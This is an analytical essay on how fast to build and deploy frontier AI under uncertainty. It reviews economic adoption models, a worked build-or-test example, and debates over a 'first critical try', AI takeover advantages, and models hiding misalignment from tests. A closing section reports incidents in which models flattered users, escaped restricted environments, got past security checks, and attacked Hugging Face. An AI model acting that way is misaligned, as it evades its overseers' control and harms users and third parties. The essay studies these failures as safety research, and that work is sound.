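- The damage in a sector is between one and five times what the sector produces with the new technology.

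After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one will happen falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best policy is to start with the sectors where damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows. If output from the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, all sectors should be using it after about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

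A more productive technology can call for slower adoption. Its capabilities grow faster, so a later disaster would do more damage. It also makes the distant future so much richer that a few years of delay matter less. In this example, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that adoption of the faster-growing technology should begin sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but then spread more slowly. This conclusion holds only where a disaster would do more damage than the new technology produces. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, a more productive technology should spread faster.

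Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and one of these matters a great deal for the dispute about frontier models. They assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, even if none do. In their example with slower growth, nobody adopts the technology for about 18 years, yet people become steadily more confident that it is safe because no disaster has happened. This makes sense only if researchers are studying the technology in the meantime and would discover how it could cause a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the assumption for simplicity and think it reasonable, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widely used. But they acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

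### Learning by acting

The argument for waiting can reverse if people learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "dependent learning" and credit Freeman, and Miller and Lad, with pointing it out the year before. If people could learn about the valley only by building the dam, building would bring 2 and waiting only 1.

The result depends on how much people have to do to learn. Suppose that flooding a tenth of the valley would reveal whether the whole dam was worthwhile. The government would gain 0.1 in the first period. If the news was good, it would flood the rest and gain 6, and if the news was bad, it would be left with a tenth of the loss, 0.4. The average gain would be 0.1 + 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.9, which is much better than flooding the whole valley at once and almost as good as waiting for the biologists. So when people can learn only by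 acting, they should often act on a small scale first. Someone who applies this to AI has to show both that some step is necessary and how small a step would provide the information.

Fisher and Hanemann also doubted that learning by acting was as common as it seemed. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. But a government that wants to know whether a forest's plants have medical uses can send biologists to study them without cutting down any trees. Frontier AI involves both kinds of question. A developer may have to train a larger model to learn exactly what it can do, but researchers discovered emergent misalignment in an existing model.

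*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) takes up Acemoglu and Lensman's question but assumes that people can discover harm only through real use. In its model, a government chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods. Wider use in the first period makes any harm more likely to be discovered.

Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, also does damage of 4. Without any chance to learn, the government should allow AI only if the probability of harm is below 25%. But if the government can withdraw AI after the first period, and gives both periods equal weight, it should allow AI even at 30%. The first period then brings 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 on average, but the government learns whether AI is harmful. It keeps AI only if it is harmless, so the second period brings 0.7 on average,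 and the two periods together bring 0.5. By the same calculation, the government should accept any probability of harm up to 40%.

If the government cannot withdraw AI, full use at 30% loses 0.2 in both periods, so there is again a case for delay. Even then, Gans finds that limited early use can be best, because it may reveal the harm while the harm is still small.

Gans reaches a different conclusion from Acemoglu and Lensman mainly because he makes a different assumption about how people learn. His assumption is plausible for harms that depend on how people use AI, such as misinformation and job losses. It also suits harms people can recover from, since the government has to be able to use what it learned in the first period. But it does not justify letting a loss of control happen in order to learn about it.

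### One model and four choices

In an invented example, a developer is considering a model that is hazardous with probability 0.1. Building it here means training it fully and putting it to use, which gains 10 if the model is safe and loses H if it is hazardous. The developer has four options.

It can build now. On average this brings 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × H = 9 − 0.1H.

The developer can test an early version first. The test costs 1, catches 80% of hazardous models and never rejects a safe one. If it finds a hazard, the developer gives up the project. Safe models still contribute 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, and the probability that the model is hazardous and the test misses it is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the test is contained, so that the model cannot harm anyone during it, this option brings 9 − 1 − 0.02H = 8 − 0.02H on average.

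Suppose instead that the test is not contained, and that a hazardous model causes the harm during the test half the time. The probability of harm during the test is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. In the other half of hazardous cases, the test still misses one model in five, which adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The total probability is 0.06, so the option's expected value is 8 − 0.06H.

The developer can also wait and study the problem without running the model, for example by working on theory or on weaker models. Suppose the study and the delay reduce the expected value by 3, and the study catches 80% of hazardous models. The expected value of this option is then 9 − 3 − 0.02H = 6 − 0.02H.

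Finally, the developer can decide never to build, which brings 0.

| Loss if the model is hazardous (H) | Build now | Test, not contained | Wait and study | Never build | Test, contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 40 | 5 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 100 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 350 | −26 | −13 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

If only the uncontained test is available, the developer should build now if H is below 25, test if it is between 25 and 50, wait if it is between 50 and 300, and never build if it is above 300. Building now and testing are equally good when 9 − 0.1H = 8 − 0.06H, which gives H = 25. Testing and waiting are equally good when 8 − 0.06H = 6 − 0.02H, which gives H = 50. Waiting is worth nothing when 6 − 0.02H = 0, which gives H = 300.

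A contained test catches as many hazards as waiting does and costs 2 less, so it beats waiting at every H. It also beats building now when H is above 12.5, and beats never building when H is below 400. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) recommends a similar policy. A regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a restricted trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

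If the developer learns nothing by waiting, waiting yields 6 − 0.1H, which is always 3 less than building now. When H is above 90, never building is better than either.

The developer is equally uncertain about the model in every version of the example, since the probability of a hazard is always 0.1. But the best choice can be to build at once, test, wait or never build, depending on how great the harm could be, how well the developer can contain the test, and how much people can learn without running the model. Unpredictability alone therefore favours neither caution nor building.

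The best choice in the example depends heavily on these facts. When H is 100, the uncontained test beats waiting only if a hazardous model has less than a 25% chance of causing the harm during the test. When H is 200, the limit falls to 12.5%, so a developer needs better containment as the possible harm grows. With H at 100 and the original uncontained test, waiting is the better choice only if it catches more than 60% of hazardous models.

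### What the calculation leaves out

The developer in the example knows that the test catches 80% of hazardous models, but a real developer can measure a test's detection rate only for kinds of hazard that people have already named. Although nobody can really estimate such a figure, suppose there is also a 2% chance of a hazard that nobody has thought of and that neither the test nor the study can detect. The probability that the model is safe falls to 0.88. Waiting then brings 8.8 − 3 − 0.04H = 5.8 − 0.04H, which reaches zero at H = 145 instead of 300. Building now and testing become worse by the same amount as waiting, so the developer should still switch from building to testing at H = 25 and from testing to waiting at H = 50. Such hazards strengthen the case for never building, but they strengthen the case for waiting only if people might discover them by waiting.

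People may not know the probability even of hazards they have named. Suppose H is 100 and only the uncontained test is available. The developer should then build now if the probability of a hazard is below 2.5%, test if it is between 2.5% and 5%, wait if it is between 5% and about 23%, and never build if it is higher. Expert estimates differ by far more than these thresholds do. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a survey of experts and forecasters on extreme risks from AI in which the 75th-percentile estimate was about 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate. Two people who put the probability at 0.3% and 30% would disagree about whether to build now or never, even if they agreed about everything else in the example. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for rules that do as well as possible when people learn in the way that is worst for the regulator.

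The paper also points out that the scientists and companies best placed to learn about the dangers often disagree with regulators about how far to develop the technology, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs honestly. A regulator using the example would have to get most of the numbers from the developer.

The developer may also choose badly even if it knows all the numbers, because it does not bear all the losses. Suppose it bears only a tenth of H. It will then choose as if H were ten times smaller, and with the uncontained test it will build immediately whenever H is below 250. When H is close to 250, building immediately loses about 16 on average for everyone together, while waiting would gain about 1. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies that ignore part of the damage likewise adopt the new technology too early. They may also adopt it first in the wrong places.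 Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy.

A government could correct this by taxing each company an amount equal to the expected harm it ignores, but it would need detailed knowledge of the harm in every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also suggest temporarily banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most damage. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such taxes do not achieve the best outcome because developers disagree about the risk and a regulator cannot see what they believe. Developers also do not receive all the benefits of what they build, which by itself gives them too little reason to build.

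Even if the numbers are honest and the developer counts everyone's losses, the calculation only adds up gains and losses, without considering who gains and who loses. When H is 40, building now brings 5 on average, but people who gain nothing from the model and never agreed to the risk might bear the whole loss of 40.

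## How many chances there are to correct a mistake

People who build in order to find out rely on being able to try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. Engineers made boilers, bridges and aeroplanes safer this way. A developer who tests a model before using it follows the same process. In the worked example, the test was worth running only because the developer could still give up the project afterwards.

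Trial and error fails if people cannot see the fault, if a failed attempt does irreversible harm, or if so much depends on the technology by the time they find the fault that nobody will change it. A developer with hundreds of attempts left can learn from most of its mistakes, but with only one left it needs to know beforehand that the attempt will work, which is what advocates of precaution ask for.

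### Faults that stay out of sight

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by the independent AI safety researcher John Wentworth, lists reasons why people may miss a fault. In one example, a software executive worried about errors pays programmers a bonus for changes that reduce the number of error messages on the executive's dashboard. The programmers soon stop writing code that reports errors. Customers have as many problems as before, and probably more as time goes on, but the executive no longer hears about them.

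Wentworth thinks developers do the same to themselves when they have people judge a model's answers and train it to earn good ratings. This fixes some faults, but people consistently overlook certain kinds of mistake, and the training favours answers whose mistakes are of those kinds. This can happen even if the model is neither clever nor deceitful. He thinks a company building AGI is quite likely to fail this way, by training until a problem no longer shows while its cause remains. Bowman's "bumpers" plan is open to the same objection.

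Organisations have always hidden problems from themselves, and Wentworth argues that humanity has survived this only because it was hard to wipe everyone out with twentieth-century abilities.

People can also miss a fault because they do not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines someone asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator. It works as promised, and its owner publishes the plans without anyone having thought to ask whether the design could also be used to make a bomb. Running the generator would never have raised that question. An AI could raise it, but people would have to be able to check its warning. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says the ritual lets people see distant places, the lord cannot tell who is right without learning a lot of chemistry or mixing explosives himself.

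Some faults take too long to appear in testing. Engines ran more smoothly on leaded petrol, and no laboratory test would have shown what the lead did to people over decades. Countries eventually corrected the mistake by taking the lead out, but only after exposing whole populations to it.

Wentworth's examples show that the loop can fail in ordinary ways, without a sudden leap in ability, but they give little indication of how likely such failures are with AI. He reasons that people will probably survive if the loop works, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it fails. That is sensible advice even if those cases are rare.

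In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), the researcher and novelist Max Harms estimates the odds that extremely careful people could improve an AI step by step until it reliably accepted correction. He imagines an AI of roughly human ability, running as thousands of copies and already trained to accept correction, whose makers can read its thoughts, probe its internal workings and set traps for it. He gives them a 75% chance of getting past a sudden jump in ability, 50% of getting past deception and hidden problems, and 30% of getting past their own confusion about what they are aiming for. Treating these as independent, he multiplies them and gets about 11%. He thinks the attempt would be reckless, but he rejects Wentworth's certainty that it would fail.

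A critic replied in the comments that training could reward such an AI for sounding as though it had searched its own mind for bad plans, but not for actually searching, and that faking the search might well be easier. Harms's figures deserve little weight, since he offers them only as thinking out loud.

### Technology that people will no longer change

A fault may stay in place even when everybody can see it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, industries, laws and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, the motor car, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century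 thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this dilemma of control. He advised people to prefer decisions that they could easily reverse, and to keep a technology flexible for as long as possible. His advice partly supports each side of the dispute about AI. He accepted that people learn about a technology largely by using it, but his advice is a reason not to let their dependence on it grow faster than their understanding.

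A single AI model is much easier to replace than a road network, at least if its developer has not published the weights. But customers, staff and governments may come to depend on AI so much that they could not stop using it. If all the available models shared a fault, replacing one with another would not help.

Still, the mistakes that Collingridge's dilemma describes can be corrected, even if doing so is expensive. Countries paid to switch to unleaded petrol once they decided the harm from lead was serious enough. An AI that could prevent people from correcting it would be a much harder problem.

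### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, made the best-known statement of this problem in his 2022 post *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He wrote that people need to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they operate an AI intelligent enough that it would kill everyone if misaligned. Such an AI might get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to assemble the parts of a microscopic weapon, or it might build something smarter than itself on computers it had hacked.

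Yudkowsky accepted that people can learn many things beforehand from weaker systems. He also thought that, with unlimited attempts, they would work out within a hundred years which ideas were right. In his view, most of the danger comes from having to get several important things right on the first attempt, without being told which ones they are.

He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. "Before" is the period when no AI is powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist correction. "After" is when some AI, or some group of them, could do so if it preferred to. Researchers can safely test their methods only Before, but need them to work After. Those tests cannot show what an AI would do with a realistic chance of taking over, because no AI has one Before.

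Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a co-worker called Bob, whom somebody is thinking of making dictator of the country. That person could first make Bob mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching, that they could beat him up, and that he would not get the real job if he misbehaved. As the real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, which is a very different temptation.

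The example illustrates well a test that is much better at rejecting a candidate than at approving one. If Bob bullies the town, nobody should give him the country. If he behaves well, the town has learned little, because a patient tyrant would have done the same as a decent man. How little depends on how many tyrants are patient. The example gives no estimate of that, and no reason to think that Bob is a tyrant. The town could also learn about him in other ways, such as talking to people who had worked under him when he thought nobody was checking.

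AI researchers have some advantages over the townspeople, because they can copy the model, run it thousands of times and examine its internal workings. They can also try to persuade it that it has a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this deception tests only an AI gullible enough to believe it. To conclude anything about a more capable AI, researchers need a theory of how a mind changes as it becomes more capable, and they cannot check that theory until they have to rely on it.

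To show how misleading a good record can be, the two imagine aliens who will give Earth great wealth if it makes a delivery to a distant star, and destroy it if the delivery fails. Scientists who knew only Newton's physics would have many successful predictions behind them, but the delivery would still fail because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light. The only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A theory can therefore work everywhere people have tried it and fail beyond that. However, engineers have rightly relied on Newton's laws for new journeys within the solar system. The dispute is over whether the move from Before to After is more like a trip to Mars or a trip to another star, and an analogy cannot settle it.

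### Carlsmith's four kinds of advantage

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that needing to succeed on the first try proves little by itself. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since poison would kill the drinker before they could learn from the mistake, but people drink because poison is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith also argues that the first try isn't special, because anyone who never wants a certain failure to happen has to avoid it on every later try too.

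People also sometimes get a complicated thing right the first time, as they did with the Moon landing, by rehearsing in safer settings that are similar enough to the real one to make them confident. Carlsmith thinks the central worry about AI is that this approach won't work, and that this claim needs its own argument. He also points out that a developer may be uncertain about something its skill does not affect. For example, if training does not tend to produce AIs that fake good behaviour, even a careless developer would be safe, although going ahead without knowing this would still be an alarming gamble.

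He then asks when people would begin to depend on an AI's motives instead of its limits. He answers with the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried, and distinguishes four types.

| Type of advantage | What it means | Prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from others | People can aim to keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
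| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together, and is able to coordinate | Harder, because people will probably need AIs to guard against other AIs |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if enough AIs sought power within a short time, even without coordinating | Harder still, because preventing the AIs from coordinating does not remove the danger |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Easier than the short-term type, because people have time to correct each case |

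Carlsmith thinks that preventing a unilateral advantage is plausible and worth working towards. It would require power to remain widely spread and defences to keep improving. This would be difficult if one AI could improve or copy itself so quickly that no one else could keep up.

The other types are harder to prevent because the defenses against the first may themselves rely on AIs. Defending a network against a superhuman hacker may take a superhuman defender, and supervising an AI that people cannot understand may take another AI. These AIs might then be able to take over by joining with the ones they were meant to guard against. Carlsmith suggests relying where possible on tools that are not agents and whose properties people can check, and monitoring the channels through which AIs communicate. If development continues unabated, though, he expects that some set of AIs will eventually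 have a coordination advantage.

AIs could also act at about the same time without planning to. A war or natural disaster might make it easier for all of them to seize power, or one AI's attempt might encourage others to join it. If one AI escapes its developer's control six months before the next, people have time to regain control of the first before the second escapes, but not if the gap is a few days.

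A unilateral advantage leads to disaster if one AI tries to take over, while the types that are harder to prevent require many AIs to misbehave together. That is reassuring if AIs from different companies have different faults, but much less so if developers all train them in similar ways on similar data.

The first critical try may be hard to recognise. Carlsmith notes that each AI in a series might have a better chance of taking over than the one before it, with no clear moment when the advantage appears. One success would not remove the risk, since a more powerful AI may follow. If, for illustration, each new model had an independent 2% chance of causing a failure that nobody could recover from, the chance of at least one such failure in ten models would be about 18%.

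A commenter on Carlsmith's post proposed a wider definition that would count as critical any new process people are unlikely to stop once it starts going badly, whether because they can't or because they won't. Collingridge's problem would then reduce the number of chances to correct a mistake, as Yudkowsky's does, because a chance is no use if nobody is willing to take it.

### Many attempts before a critical one

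Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, gave the fullest reply to the example of Bob in the discussion of his *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In reality, he says, there would be a long series of Bobs. The first would do an intern's work, later ones would do a junior employee's and then a manager's, and perhaps eventually they would run a real town and a real province. For disaster to come without warning, every one of them would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He adds that there would be many copies of each, from several companies, and that somebody would probably catch some of them.

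Barak thinks AI may well go badly, but that if it does, people will have "had many shots and missed them all". He expects failures to grow in size along the way, with people learning something from each one about the next. He also concedes that AI may one day be built so deeply into the world's infrastructure that if all the models turned malicious at once, they could cause damage up to human extinction. So he accepts that there could be an After, much like the one in Carlsmith's correlation cases, and disputes only how much people will know when they reach it.

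Clara Collier makes a related objection in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book. She argues that the claim that people get only one chance depends on AI leaping suddenly from subhuman to superhuman ability, and that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend this assumption. If progress is continuous, even if fast, she thinks people will have more than one chance. Yudkowsky told her that his argument does not need a sudden leap.

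Each of them is partly right. Somebody who adds weight to a bridge one kilogram at a time will still reach the load that breaks it, so gradual progress does not remove the critical threshold. But if they hear the bridge creak first, they are in a better position than somebody who drives a lorry onto it untested. Continuous progress can therefore raise the odds of passing the first critical try, and Yudkowsky and Soares would need a further argument to show that it does not raise them much.

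One of Barak's critics described a scenario in which every scheming AI above a certain level of ability can hide its plans reliably, but AIs could take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then catch and study only the weaker schemers. Just below the lower level, they would find it hard to tell whether a remedy had stopped a model from scheming or had merely made it better at hiding. Their methods would have to work all the way from the lower level to the higher one, however many models companies released in between.

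A researcher who co-wrote one of Barak's studies of scheming also disagreed with him. The researcher expects the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models get better at recognising tests and companies train against the misbehaviour they see, and expects this to look like progress. This is the same problem as Wentworth's dashboard, except that the model may also know that someone is reading the dashboard.

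One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, accepted that progress would be continuous but thought it would be too fast for that to help. He did not expect that, before the first AI that could succeed in taking over the world, an earlier one would scheme against its developer, take over the developer's data centre and get caught. If he did expect such incidents, especially repeated ones, he would agree that people would have several chances to learn. Events could settle part of this disagreement. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents was a warning, although a much milder one than he had in mind.

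In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures before it. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal by trial and error. But he argues that nothing forces them to use what they learn, and that it isn't clear which experiments resemble the real danger, so companies can continue without having solved the problem. He concludes that having a single critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for scientists.

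Methods tested Before might also keep working After. A commenter on Barak's post pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a difference between two settings does not have to be one that matters. The reply was that an AI with a real chance to take over has a motive to misbehave that it lacked before. That is a good reason to expect trouble from an AI that wants power, but the opportunity may make no difference to one that doesn't, just as most people do not steal when a shopkeeper turns away.

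Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, praised much of the book in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), but said it had not persuaded him because it ignored counterarguments he thought crucial. According to a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, one of his points is that AI will keep improving until somebody develops superintelligence, so people will face it in a world quite different from today's. They may then have better tools and much more experience, which would give them better odds than a critical try today. This assumes that they spend the intervening time learning.

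### The failures seen so far

Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that stress-tests alignment at Anthropic, is more worried than Barak but uses much of the same evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current models pretty well aligned. He borrows a scale from his colleague Chris Olah, on which making AI safe might be as hard as building the steam engine, running the Apollo programme, or solving P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. If developers only had to train away faults they could easily detect, Hubinger would rate the problem about as hard as the steam engine and expect them to solve it. But he argues that what they have seen so far is little evidence against the problem being as hard as Apollo.

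People can still check today's models by reading what they did. That will stop working when a model does things too complicated for anyone to follow, which Hubinger says has not happened yet. Researchers have seen models develop bad motives, but those models wrote down their bad reasoning, behaved badly in obvious ways and fell for invented scenarios. Catching them is therefore poor evidence that people could catch models that hide better. Hubinger expects such models partly because models get better at hiding as they become more capable.

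Another of his reasons concerns the characters a model can play. A model learns from its training text how AIs in fiction behave, and a weak model that goes wrong tends to imitate a crude fictional villain, for instance by threatening blackmail. A more capable model could convincingly imitate how a real superintelligence would behave. RL may then favour that character over the crude one, and a misaligned version of it would be far harder to catch.

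Hubinger worries most about training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. This training has hardly begun, but companies have good commercial reasons to do it. Doing well at these tasks means gathering money and influence, so the training may produce an AI with long-term aims of its own and a reason to conceal them. At the start of 2024 he put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20–25%. He also put the chance that pre-training alone would produce dangerous aims at 5–10%, but has since reduced it to 1–5% after seeing evidence from much larger models.

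For models that people can no longer check, he thinks developers will need a training method they trust before they use it, because they will not be able to tell from the finished model whether it worked. He calls this "one-shotting alignment". He suspects the best evidence about a method will come from trying it on deliberately misaligned models, which Bowman and Kaplan also want researchers to build. He also hopes researchers will learn to read a model's internal workings, since a more capable model may be better at acting aligned without being better at hiding its thoughts from this kind of inspection.

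Others at Anthropic say similar things. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, another alignment lead there, says that gradual progress lets the company improve its safeguards along with its models, but that researchers are still working "on easy mode". The same article quotes Amodei as expecting trouble particularly when AI goes from less powerful than people to more powerful. That is close to Yudkowsky's boundary, so not everyone who builds frontier models to find out denies that there is one. Those who don't deny it think the work done beforehand will get them past it safely, as Anthropic hoped in all but its pessimistic scenario.

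A reply to Hubinger called *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even an easy problem could be fatal. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Pumps had never needed brakes, so Cugnot did not fit any, and he is said to have driven into a wall. Inventors could learn from a crash like that. If the first crash killed everyone, it would not matter how easy the remaining work was. Commenters objected that Olah's scale might already allow for this difficulty. One added that although a new fatal fault could appear at any step of a gradual process, this does not make one likely at every step. The example does show that "easy" can mean either that a problem takes little work or that people can solve it without getting the last step right the first time.

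### Safety measures and the height of the fall

All of this assumes that making each model safer does no harm. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne question this. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now.

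They then apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen at some point. By a failure they mean, roughly, an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

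On this argument, people should not make AI safer. The three present this as a puzzle, since the premises are hard to reject but few people would accept the conclusion. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising does not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

A critic can argue that failure isn't certain if safety improves faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it can, because safety depends on fallible people and has to be nearly perfect, while doing damage takes no precision. A critic can also argue that failure could be made less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues allow that climbing a cliff could be a great idea if, for example, somebody fixed handles to it that helped the climber up and slowed her fall. But they think people could do little to reduce the harm of a final catastrophe.

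The reply most relevant to building to find out is that people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too, and that people would apply what they had learned too slowly.

An invented example shows where this goes wrong. Suppose AI passes through three stages, and a failure would kill 10,000 people at the first, 1 million at the second and 1 billion at the third. Without safety measures, a failure is certain at every stage AI reaches. With them, the chance at each is 50%.

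If the first failure makes people give up AI for good, going without safety measures kills 10,000 people. Using them kills about 125 million on average, because AI sometimes gets as far as the third stage before it fails. But if people carry on after each failure as though nothing had happened, going without safety measures kills about a billion people and using them kills about 500 million. The argument against safety therefore works only if people learn a great deal from small, early failures and then stop or change course. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would learn that much.

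Their argument is more convincing against measures that only delay a failure or make it less visible. Wentworth makes this kind of complaint about rewarding models for answers that look good. The three also suggest that AI that seems safe attracts more funding and so advances faster. Measures that fix the cause of a fault, or limit what any model can reach, do not have the same drawback.

### What would make the chances many or few

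If companies release many models, each only a little more capable than the last, and study them before going on, more of the models will fall in the range where a failure is both visible and survivable. Barak was reassured by a graph from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, on which he saw the length of task that AI can complete growing about fourfold a year. He thought this left useful gaps between, say, an AI that hacks as well as one expert and an AI that matches a government's best team. Progress has since looked faster. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's measure doubles about every 4.2 months, or grows about sevenfold a year. At that speed, a lesson that takes researchers six months to learn is less useful, because models advance further in the meantime.

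It also matters whether misaligned models would expose themselves independently of each other, just as it matters whether Bowman's audits miss problems independently. Suppose each misaligned model has a 20% chance of doing something that exposes it. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of ten such models is exposed is about 89%. If they all hide for the same reason, so that a test that fails to catch one would fail to catch the others, the probability stays close to 20%. Testing ten generations of models would then reveal little more than testing one. Methods that do not depend on a model's behaviour, such as reading its internal workings, could therefore add chances to catch misalignment that more behavioural testing would not.

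The distribution of power affects how many failures people could survive. If no AI can overcome the rest of the world alone, one misaligned model is a warning that people can study. If companies put copies of one model in charge of banks, power grids and the defences against other AIs, a single fault could appear in all of them at once. An organisation can apply Collingridge's advice by keeping its older systems working and not letting a model supervise its own successors, so that it can still withdraw the model when something goes wrong.

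Finally, a warning adds a chance to correct a mistake only if somebody acts on it. A company that stops, finds the cause and tests the fix on models it has not already trained against the failure learns more from one small failure than a company that patches ten without finding the cause. How often companies do this depends partly on how hard it is for them to stop, which becomes harder as customers, investors and their own researchers come to rely on the model.

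## Whether real failures have been caught and corrected

The case for building AI models to find out how they behave depends on early failures being small, visible and correctable. This section tests that assumption against six failures from 2025 and 2026. Five involve OpenAI's models and one involves Anthropic's, which may reflect how much OpenAI has published as well as how often its models go wrong.

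| Case | Foreseen in kind? | Who found it, and how late? | Who bore the harm? | Undone? | Did something similar recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update that flattered users, April 2025 | Yes | Users, within days of release | Users | The update, yes; its effects on users, no | Unclear; US states allege similar harm |
| OpenAI's long-running internal model, 2026 | Yes | OpenAI, during limited internal use | Hardly anyone outside | Mostly | Yes, in tests without the new safeguards |
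| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Hugging Face; OpenAI's own alert came three days after the news | Hugging Face and four other services | Partly | Yes, a milder escape in September |
| Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Yes | OpenAI knew in August and told the government in September | The Australian government, possibly patients | Unclear | Yes, at Hugging Face, before OpenAI knew of this case |
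| Anthropic's models in three organisations, from April 2026 | Yes | Anthropic disclosed it in July | The three organisations | Unclear | Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | OpenAI's testers, before release | Nobody, as far as is known | OpenAI cancelled the release | Too early to tell |

Researchers had foreseen the kind of hazard in every case, and had written for years about models that flatter, deceive, cheat at their tasks or escape their test environments. The cases differ much more in who noticed the problem and who it harmed.

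### Failures that OpenAI reversed or contained

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. Users soon posted examples, and three days after the release OpenAI began to restore the earlier version. The company explained in early May that it had begun to reward the model partly for users' thumbs-up ratings. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

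OpenAI could reverse the sycophantic update quickly because the model ran on its own machines. But nobody needed a public release to learn about this hazard, since researchers had measured sycophancy in language models by 2022. Restoring the old version could not undo what people had done on the model's advice. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* reports that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT feigns agreement and compassion and has encouraged paranoia and self-harm. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them.

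OpenAI's best evidence for its approach comes from a model it designed to work alone for very long periods. Some staff had limited access to the model under monitoring, and *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what they saw. In one evaluation, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The task's own instructions asked for results on a public website, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them there. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, it got past a security check to look for other people's answers and openly said so.

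OpenAI withdrew access and turned the incidents into tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that examines whole sessions, because individual steps could look harmless. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the rest to be of low severity. The rest included a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, and that failed only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

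This is close to what defenders of building to find out have in mind. Few people had access, OpenAI could stop the model, and the company used what went wrong to make better tests. But OpenAI could not take back the results, because other entrants in the public contest had seen the model's method before OpenAI removed it. Several later records credited that method, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

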